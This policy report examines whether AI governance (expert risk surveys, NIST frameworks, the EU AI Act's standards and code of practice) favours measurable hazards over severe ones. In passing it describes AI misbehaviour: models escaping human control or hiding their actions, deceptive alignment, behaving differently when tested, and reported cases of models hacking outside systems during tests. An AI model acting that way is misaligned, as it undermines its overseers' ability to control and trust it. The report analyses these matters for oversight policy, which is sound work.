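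An expert survey of the same 24 risks allows coverage to be compared with expected harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to spread 100 points across five levels of harm for each risk, assuming no new safeguards before 2030. The experts saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows four of the five risks they rated most severe and omits the other, false information.

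| Risk | Average probability of catastrophic harm | Coverage in documents |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | Neither top nor bottom five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Neither top nor bottom five |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | Bottom five |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% | Neither top nor bottom five |

None of the most severe risks is among the best covered, and power centralisation is among the worst covered. This mismatch fits the claim, but measurability isn't a convincing explanation for it. Environmental harm is also in the bottom five for coverage, even though operators can meter a data centre's electricity use. The experts put the chance of environmental harm causing a catastrophe above 10 per cent, even with practical safeguards in place. Transparency is in the top five, although people still disagree about what it would mean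 to measure it.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is, whether technical or legal frameworks for it exist, and how closely it fits established regulation. Privacy and security had laws and specialists long before chatbots existed. If existing institutions determine coverage, AI is following the same pattern as indoor radon, which the EPA could measure well but had no clear authority to control.

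MIT and CSET acknowledge serious weaknesses in the map. Most of the documents come from the United States, largely from the federal government, and many are only proposals. The language model also tends to rate a risk as covered wherever a text uses general words about governance. An earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model misinterpreted "governance failure" so badly that the category's high rank was unusable. A systematic check of the ratings is still under way. Counting documents also gives a failed bill as much weight as a binding law, just as counting questions gives every question equal weight.

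The survey's severity score averages over every outcome the experts thought might happen, so it mixes how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The top risks also score almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.47 on a five-point scale. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even with practical safeguards. They may believe that, but they may also have been reluctant to give catastrophe zero points or one when spreading 100 points across five boxes, so the percentages deserve less trust than the ranking.

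A smaller analysis, the online essay *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, found a different order. It scores 21 prominent AI policies and gives its highest average to alignment and control, the group of risks that includes AI systems escaping human direction. Yet in nearly nine in ten pairings of a policy and a risk, the policy either didn't mention the risk or required nothing about it. The policies included almost nothing on monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. If the scoring is right, policies mention the severe hazards but rarely set requirements for them. That would be closer to the original claim than anything in the MIT and CSET map, but scores from a single essay are weak evidence.

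### Are bias and hallucination minor?

All of this evidence supports the claim only if the well-covered hazards are less severe. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put false information among the five most severe risks, and their definition includes falsehoods that an AI system produces by accident. Many people who worry about AI catastrophes nevertheless treat bias and hallucination as minor, and a single event usually is minor, such as when a chatbot gets a date wrong or picks the stereotyped answer in a quiz.

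Discrimination covers an even wider range. The experts used a severity scale from MIT FutureTech that runs from "noticeable bias" to global systemic oppression. Real cases have already been much more severe than noticeable bias. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and families lost their savings and homes. During those years, it used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign.

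The bias benchmark BBQ would not detect discrimination in a benefits office. One of its questions describes a doctor with two patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which has had healthy habits recently. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Such questions are a good test of whether a model relies on stereotypes, but BBQ's 58,492 questions cover only nine characteristics, from a mainly Western point of view. Finding discrimination in a benefits office would take records of real decisions, a fair comparison between applicants, and some agreement about what fairness requires. Severe discrimination can therefore be hard to measure, and a benchmark with many bias questions can still miss the worst of it.

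Hallucination, too, can be a minor or a severe hazard. Suppose people ask a chatbot a billion medical questions a year, one answer in a million is dangerously wrong, and one in ten of those wrong answers kills somebody. The chatbot would cause 100 deaths a year. A model that adds a one-in-1,000 annual chance of an attack killing 100,000 people would cause the same number on average, so neither hazard is minor when measured by expected deaths.

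Benchmarks are also bad at finding rare, deadly hallucinations. By the rule of three, a tester would have to ask a model about three million medical questions and get no dangerous answers to show with 95% confidence that such answers are rarer than one in a million. TruthfulQA has 790 questions, and most of the errors it can catch are common misconceptions.

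## How does NIST decide which AI risks to address?

Congress and two presidents have told NIST, the American government's measurement agency, which AI risks to work on, and in one case which topics to delete. This makes the bias towards measurable risks that you would expect from a measurement agency harder to find in its AI work.

### What the 2023 framework contains

Congress called for a framework on AI risk in a 2020 law. NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023, after three workshops and public comments on two drafts. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations in any industry that build or use AI. It lets these organisations set their own tolerance for risk where no law or industry rule sets one.

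NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a hospital is considering software that predicts which patients will need intensive care. Under Govern, the hospital decides who is responsible for the software. Under Map, staff list what could go wrong, such as missing a patient whose records are incomplete. Under Measure, they test how often that happens, and under Manage, they decide whether to fix the software, restrict it or drop it.

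NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be reliable, safe and secure, and it should protect privacy and treat people fairly. The people responsible for it should be open about it and answer for its results, and users should be able to understand why it produced them.

The Measure function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has an item for each characteristic of trustworthy AI, such as "safe", and another for environmental impact. It has no separate item for weapons or for AI systems that escape human control, although an organisation could consider both under "safe". This may be partly because NIST published the framework only two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

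NIST prioritises risks by severity, though not in its list of characteristics. It wants organisations to give the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death. If "catastrophic risks are present", they should stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks. This instruction is strongly worded, but each organisation judges for itself whether a risk is catastrophic.

### What to do about a risk that nobody can measure

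NIST warns that failing to measure a risk doesn't mean that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". This warning is neutral, though people sometimes remember only the part about low risk. By contrast, the medical-device standard ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of a serious harm to assume a reasonable worst case.

Two items in the Measure function put the warning into practice. Measure 1.1 has organisations choose metrics for the most significant risks first and properly document those that "will not – or cannot – be measured". Measure 3.2 has them consider ways to track risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or that have no metrics yet. ISO and IEC's drafting rules don't let a committee require a product property that can't be verified, but NIST can include risks that can't be measured because its framework isn't a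 pass-or-fail test for products.

NIST also warns that people can oversimplify or game metrics, and that metrics may reflect things unrelated to the harm they are meant to measure.

The framework can favour measurable risks once an organisation has to decide how to spend its money. NIST describes the Manage function as allocating resources to "mapped and measured risks", and Manage 1.2 bases priorities on impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". Suppose a company finds that its chatbot leaks a customer's details once in 10,000 conversations. It also worries that the same system might one day delete all its records, but has no idea how likely this is. The company should record both risks, but only the leak has a measured rate that a manager can promise to halve by next year. The lack of a known method for treating the deletion risk could also lower its priority.

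There is little public evidence on how often organisations document the risks they can't measure, or whether doing so changes their decisions. The framework doesn't require anyone to publish these records, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an organisation documented these risks carefully or not at all. NIST concedes that using the framework won't provide the right incentives on its own. BP's experience at Texas City is a reason to doubt that documenting risks changes decisions, because its staff recorded the warning signs of an explosion while its executives watched the injury rate.

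### How weapons entered the guidance

In October 2023 President Joe Biden used an executive order to direct NIST to write guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and on "dual-use" models that could seriously threaten security. NIST released the resulting generative AI guidance, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The document is a "profile", which applies the general framework to a particular use or technology.

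AI 600-1 covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. The risks are listed alphabetically, so help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons comes first and confabulation, the document's term for hallucination, comes second. The list also includes bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright.

NIST included weapons even though the profile cites research in which the models of the time gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine could. It was therefore willing to cover a severe risk that looked small in the available tests. But it limited the profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base" and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This limit is the clearest sign in NIST's guidance of something like a filter that favors measurable hazards over severe ones, although evidence that a risk exists is a lower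 bar than a reliable test for it. The limit would still tend to exclude a disaster that has never happened and that current models can't cause.

The draft guidance on dual-use models, NIST AI 800-1, deals only with severe misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A developer following it would estimate before training how people might misuse a model, decide how much risk is acceptable, protect the model from theft, and delay its release until the risk is under control. A second draft, which added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse, appeared in January 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. As of late 2026, NIST's list of announcements includes the second draft but no final version.

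Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had already used NIST's framework to address catastrophic harm. In November 2023, Barrett, Newman and colleagues published a profile for general-purpose AI that follows the framework item by item. Under Map 5.1, for example, organisations record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. The Berkeley profile adds factors that could make an impact catastrophic, including the same failure across several essential services, a model's ability to deceive people, and the loss of human control over a system. It also cites Measures 1.1 and 3.2 as reasons to track important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured".

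The Berkeley group mainly had to decide which outcomes were bad enough to need separate attention, and none of this required a new test. NIST's structure therefore can't have kept those risks out of the 2023 text. The drawback is that two companies could read the same list of factors and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and neither has to use the profile.

### What changed in 2025

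The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models and write guidance such as AI 800-1. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its announcement, the department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The next month, the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework, the plan directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan also gave NIST new work. March slides from NIST (2026) list national-security evaluations of AI, a possible benchmark for detecting deepfakes, and tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

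| Subject | Instruction from 2025 | How well can people measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Remove references | Electricity use is easy to meter |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Remove references | Many bias tests exist, though they are poor at finding discrimination in real decisions |
| Misinformation | Remove references | A tester can count false answers, but not easily their effect on the public |
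| Help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons | Make it a priority | A tester can measure what a model can do, but not how often attacks will follow |
| Chinese propaganda and censorship | Test for it | A tester can compare answers to politically sensitive questions |

The administration objected politically to the topics that lost attention, including bias and data centres' electricity use. An agency that simply preferred easy measurements would have kept electricity use, and probably bias too, since so many benchmark questions cover it. Attention also didn't simply move from minor harms to severe ones, because false information lost attention too, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put it among the five most severe AI risks.

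The word "demonstrable" may explain more about which severe risks gained priority. A laboratory can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack, but it can't demonstrate in advance that AI will concentrate power in a few hands, another risk that those experts rated among the worst. The word therefore seems to exclude that risk. But this administration would probably have prioritized national security anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the wording mattered.

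The deletions may matter less than they sound. The 2023 framework comes closest to addressing climate change in its item on environmental impact, and misinformation is more prominent in the generative AI profile than in the framework itself. Removing the phrase "diversity, equity, and inclusion" wouldn't necessarily remove fairness, which is a separate characteristic. In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, NIST still described the revision as in progress, and the 2023 text remained available.

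### Better tests, and for what

While the revision was under way, NIST wrote several reports on testing and monitoring AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* describes NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations that was open for comments until 31 March 2026. A companion report, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model for analysing their results. Another, AI 800-4, reviews the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release.

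These documents deal more with the quality of a test than with the choice of risk. A benchmark of minor hazards could follow the best statistical practice and still, like the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues counted, contain nothing about weapons. Some commenters wanted the benchmark guide to take account of different kinds of failure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of their tasks, so their benchmark scores are identical. One always fails at the same kind of task, which its users can learn to do themselves. The other fails unpredictably, which makes it much more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

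In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A draft framework released the following month instead gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives (ANSI, 2026, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*). That suits a hospital whose worst risk appears in no public benchmark, but it also lets a careless company choose objectives it knows it can meet.

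For severe risks, officials have partly reversed the order that the original claim predicts, first declaring a risk important and then paying for ways to measure it. Biden's order named chemical weapons in 2023. Three years later, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the government's AI centre.

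By then the centre had changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems.

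On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. To study a dangerous task, researchers can have volunteers attempt a harmless one that needs similar skills. If 10 per cent of beginners succeed alone and 20 per cent succeed with the model, a study would need about 260 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 30 in each group, the chance would be about one in five, and a company could easily mistake a failure to detect the difference for evidence of safety. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027.

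### Agents that act without instructions

NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. In slides from that year, Schlenoff notes that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. In April, NIST (2026) described work that included ways to identify agents and authorise their actions. A tester can check fairly easily whether an agent without permission can open a file, but it is much harder to establish whether an agent with permission will misuse its access. The early work therefore leans towards the part of the problem that can be checked.

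In October, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits or undermine human oversight. The definition excludes cases where an attacker has directed the agent to act.

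The three agencies set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, shutting an agent down, strengthening containment before restarting it, and notifying the government. A company can follow these practices without knowing how often agents escape their limits, much as a maker of medical software can follow strict development rules without knowing how often the software fails.

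Disasters and politics explain this guidance better than progress in measurement does. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting in May, prompted by the Action Plan, that drew more than 400 people. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models hacked outside systems during tests. These incidents may have made the work more urgent, but the government had already started it.

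Outsiders now have more trouble seeing who sets these priorities. The White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same Associated Press investigation, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent leader and "has stopped publishing its research". The centre can't have stopped publishing altogether, since the draft on uplift came out two weeks later.

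## Why has the EU written standards for some AI risks and a code of practice for others?

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike NIST's framework, so companies need to know what counts as compliance. For AI in sensitive settings such as hiring, the EU planned to tell them through harmonised standards. For the most capable general-purpose models, it has relied on a code of practice, which is voluntary and has less legal force. The code covers the more catastrophic risks, and it was finished long before the standards were. If measurable minor hazards tended to be codified ahead of severe ones, we would expect the opposite order.

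### How the law picks out risky AI

The AI Act bans some uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and apps that make fake nude images of real people. High-risk systems are one level below these, and a company may sell them if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan.

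Legislators chose the high-risk uses by judging what was at stake for the people affected. They did not have to measure how often CV-screening software wrongly rejects applicants before listing it. A company can still avoid the high-risk rules if it decides that its system poses no significant risk, documents its reasons and registers the system.

A list of uses works badly for a large language model, since the same model can score an exam or help a hacker. EU governments and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating the law. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risk covers large-scale harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so someone has to decide which models could cause it.

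### Computing power as a proxy for danger

The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ and be over, though it would hardly be more dangerous.

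Computing power is a useful proxy because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But it doesn't show what a particular model can do. A small model trained on genetic sequences might be more useful to someone making a biological weapon than a huge one trained on novels.

The threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous ability that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and half that in 2027, when a model with that ability would fall below the threshold. A finished model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the count of training operations.

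The law allows for the threshold to be wrong in either direction. A developer above it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. The threshold therefore works as a warning sign, like the blood tests for liver damage in drug trials. A false alarm means some testing and paperwork for the developer. Missing a model that poses systemic risk is worse, because its developer has none of the extra duties until the Commission notices.

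### Waiting for the first standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025.

Some of the trouble was in the drafts. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Vague technical requirements are what you would expect if the committee lacked good tests, but the other problems could happen in any large project. The committee had also started work more than a year before the law was final, so the text it was working from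 kept changing.

ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025. The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. It moved the rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

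According to the official text, Parliament adopted its position on this amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. Parliament's timeline gives the adoption date as 29 May, which is almost certainly a mistake. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

The delay will have effects beyond the new deadlines. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A CV-sorting program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without meeting the requirements.

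### Why a management standard came first

The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication by the end of that month. The presumption of compliance began on 14 October, when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal. The Parliament's timeline gives October as the publication date, but that is the month of the citation.

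The presumption covers only what EN 18286 covers. The standard sets out how a company should organise its work on AI, including who is responsible, what the company documents and how it controls changes over a system's life. An auditor can check that a firm selling CV software has put someone in charge of testing for bias, without deciding how much bias is too much. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a consumer group praises the standard for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify.

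This looks like the pattern in medical and aviation software, where committees that couldn't set a failure rate wrote rules about the developer's work. But a management standard was also easier to write, because the committee could have borrowed much of its structure from ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard published in 2023. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute because its purpose and basic idea of risk differed from the AI Act's. Management standards of this kind deal largely with what could stop an organisation from meeting its objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to other people.

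The Commission's criteria for judging standards would, if anything, have favoured a different order. They call for reproducible tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way, much like the ISO and IEC drafting rule, and for requirements that concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard is mostly about the company. It was on the list of standards because the AI Act requires high-risk developers to have a quality management system, so the committee did not invent this requirement to avoid the harder ones, which are taking longer.

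### Why fairness has no agreed test

Harm to fundamental rights can be severe. Some Dutch families, for example, lost their homes after being falsely accused of benefit fraud. Testers can measure discrimination in many ways, but they have much more trouble agreeing on which measure should be equal across groups.

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation of job adverts on Facebook. In France, the platform showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93 per cent of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6 per cent of the time, although the advertisers hadn't asked for either sex. Regulators in France and the Netherlands found this discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its software looks for the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. Measuring more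 precisely who saw the adverts would not settle this disagreement.

The problem gets harder when people want several kinds of fairness at once. Napolitano imagines software that screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, where past discrimination has left 50 qualified people in one group and 20 in the other. Suppose that in each group the software finds 80 per cent of the qualified people and wrongly recommends 10 per cent of the unqualified people.

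| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 5 | 8 |
| Total recommended | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The software makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, so by that measure it is fair. But it recommends nearly twice as many people from group A, and an employer who interviews a recommended person from group B is more likely to be disappointed. This isn't a defect of the particular numbers. If p is the qualified share of a group, t the share of qualified people recommended and f the share of unqualified people recommended, the chance that a recommended person is qualified is

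pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, this chance must also differ, unless the software recommends no unqualified people. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and that choice depends on their idea of a fair society.

The committee's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. As Napolitano describes it, the draft accepts that a system can't do best on every measure at once. Developers would have to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set how much error they will tolerate before they run the tests. They would record all this in a "bias profile", which would at least stop a company from running many tests and reporting only the one it passed.

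The draft requires developers to test their data and the system's output, but only recommends testing what happens to people in the real world. A company would have to check whether its software recommends men and women at different rates, but not whether women end up with fewer jobs. This closely fits the original claim, because the required test measures a proxy for the harm rather than the harm itself. A practical excuse is that the employer makes the final decision and the developer may never see it. The committee could still change the draft.

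### Should a committee make this choice?

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated the essential requirements and left technical details to standards. The Commission defends this approach for AI too. Writing technical specifications takes specialists, and the companies that will follow the specifications know what is workable. Without a standard, each developer would have to decide for itself what a phrase like "appropriate" data practices means, and would probably choose the reading that suited it. Anyone can comment on a standard during a public enquiry, the Commission checks the finished version before citing it, and national governments or the European Parliament can formally object afterwards.

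The case against is that choosing between kinds of fairness isn't a technical detail. Voters can remove a legislator who makes a bad choice about discrimination, but they can't remove an engineer on a committee. Judges also tend to decide discrimination cases on their facts, asking whether a practice with unequal effects serves a legitimate aim and whether there was a less harmful way to achieve it. A standard that replaced these questions with one permitted percentage would be easy to check but would sometimes give the wrong answer.

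The draft on bias lets the developer choose the percentage instead of fixing one. This eases the worry that unelected committees will impose their values, but it means a private company would choose what counts as fair and share its reasons only with the authorities. Napolitano points out that rejected applicants would have no right to see the bias profile, and that most Annex III systems don't need an outside audit before they go on sale. The two regulators ruled on Facebook's adverts only after a campaign group had investigated them.

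The Commission could write the rules itself, in what the AI Act calls common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. One advantage is that the Commission, unlike a standards committee, would answer to the Parliament for the rules. But it would still need a test, and nobody has agreed on one.

### Who sits on the committee

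JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it had no official statistics on who the experts worked for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one.

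It did cite a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That majority is less reassuring than it sounds, because a consultant with clients in the technology industry might well count as independent. This is one reason the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount is also weak evidence of who has time to write the drafts.

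Some of the other side's influence is easier to establish. Four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, environmentalists and trade unions follow the committee's work. The small-business group leads the working group that produced the quality management standard and is now working on risk management. The trade unions' confederation, ETUC, leads a group on inclusiveness, but the EU gives it only about €366,000 a year for all its standards work. The environmental group seems mostly to watch. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, who can't vote or draft.

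Outsiders can't easily find out what these people argued for, because the committee's working documents are confidential. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it would have to refuse requests for minutes and drafts because releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It accepted that the public has a right to see harmonised standards, which the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024, but argued that drafts have no legal effect and so aren't part of EU law.

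In April 2026, Ombudsman Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. Her office closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later she nevertheless called for more transparency about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Minutes would be particularly useful for judging the claim about measurability, since they would contain any evidence that the committee dropped a serious harm because nobody could test for it.

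### The code's four named risks

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code of practice, and they took comments from about a thousand participants. They started in September 2024 and published the final code in July 2025. That took less than ten months, while the first AI standard took 41 months from request to citation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

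The code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks for every model it covers. Testers can measure something relevant to each risk, but much less than the harm itself.

| Risk | What it means | What a tester can measure | What is much harder to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks | Whether the model can break into test systems | How often real attackers would succeed with its help |
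| CBRN | Making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier | How far it helps beginners with a harmless task that needs similar skills | Whether anyone would complete a weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful people | Whether volunteers change their minds after talking to it | The effect of millions of conversations on an election |
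| Loss of control | People becoming unable to direct, change or shut down a model | Whether it disobeys or hides its actions in a staged task | Whether it would do the same outside the test |

The drafters seem to have given the scale of the possible disaster priority over ease of measurement when they chose this list. It includes loss of control but not discrimination, even though bias has far more benchmarks. Early drafts named large-scale discrimination, but in March 2025 the drafters moved it to an optional list. Signatories still have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide that a particular one doesn't apply. Critics of the change could fairly reply that discrimination by a model with hundreds of millions of users is also large-scale harm.

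### What the code requires when tests are weak

The code requires each company that signs it to define measurable "tiers" for each of the four risks. These are levels of capability that would call for stronger safeguards. For other systemic risks, a company can use different criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. Measurability therefore affects how a company must handle a named risk, not whether the code names it. The danger is that a company will choose tiers that are convenient to test. For loss of control, it might measure whether a model can copy itself to another computer and pay less attention to whether it would try.

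The company sets the tiers itself, usually from the safety framework it had already written. It must then leave a safety margin because its tests are imperfect. Suppose it has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and its testers think they might be underestimating the model by up to 15 percentage points. It should add those safeguards when the measured score reaches 45 per cent. The 15-point margin is a judgement, and a company in a hurry has a reason to choose a smaller one.

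Signatories also have to go beyond fixed lists of questions and test a model in an open-ended way, looking for abilities or behaviour that nobody predicted. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. If they can't put a number on a risk, they can describe its probability and severity in words such as "moderate" or "critical". No ISO or IEC committee could turn such descriptions into a requirement, but they keep a poorly understood risk in the assessment.

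Other parts of the code concern the organisation, as EN 18286 does. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment requiring companies to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective. Companies must also give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published this guidance more than a year after the code, partly because the wording needed clarifying.

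The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, has proposed combining capability tests with safety tests, because either kind can mislead on its own. One model might refuse 99 of 100 requests for help with a weapon but answer the other expertly. Another might agree to half of them but lack the knowledge to help. The second model would look worse on a safety test, and the first would look worse on a capability test. Using both tests would show that the first model is the one whose safeguards matter, and how well those safeguards work. Both tests can still fail if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

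### What signatories don't get

As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the Parliament's timeline. It presents the code as a comparable practical tool. But Regulation 2026/1744 states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so it removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal legal act.

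Suppose a developer follows every measure in the code, and its new model stays below the tier the developer set for cyberattacks. The Commission could still conclude that the tier was too high and that the developer had broken the law. If a cited standard had set the tier, the law would presume that the developer complied, and the Commission would have to overcome that presumption or address the flaw in the standard. A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

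Signing the code still has advantages. A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while a company that hasn't signed has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting fines.

The lack of a presumption may be sensible while the tests are this weak. If a model could be presumed safe under a standard because it had passed today's benchmarks, that could repeat the mistake doctors made with heart-rhythm drugs in the 1980s, and replacing the standard might take years. But the people who drafted the code weren't choosing between a code and a standard. The 2023 request for standards came before the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were final, and the Act provides for codes to be used until standards exist. Timing probably explains the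 use of a code at least as well as the difficulty of measurement does.

The rules for the most capable models have therefore taken effect first. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that their developers' duties began in August 2025 and that enforcement of the Act more generally began on 2 August 2026. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had recently, which had affected the EU and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from several AI safety organisations. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations, starting with computing power and test results. The 10²⁵ threshold, though it is the most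 precise number in this part of the law, also depends on developers counting their operations honestly.

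## Can severe AI risks be regulated before they can be measured well?

The EU's code of practice named loss of control as a risk before anyone had a good test for it. California and New York have since passed binding laws that similarly define the harm they want to prevent and leave companies to work out how likely it is. Other substitutes for a measured rate of disasters include thresholds for dangerous abilities, rough estimates of probability, and written arguments that a model is safe enough.

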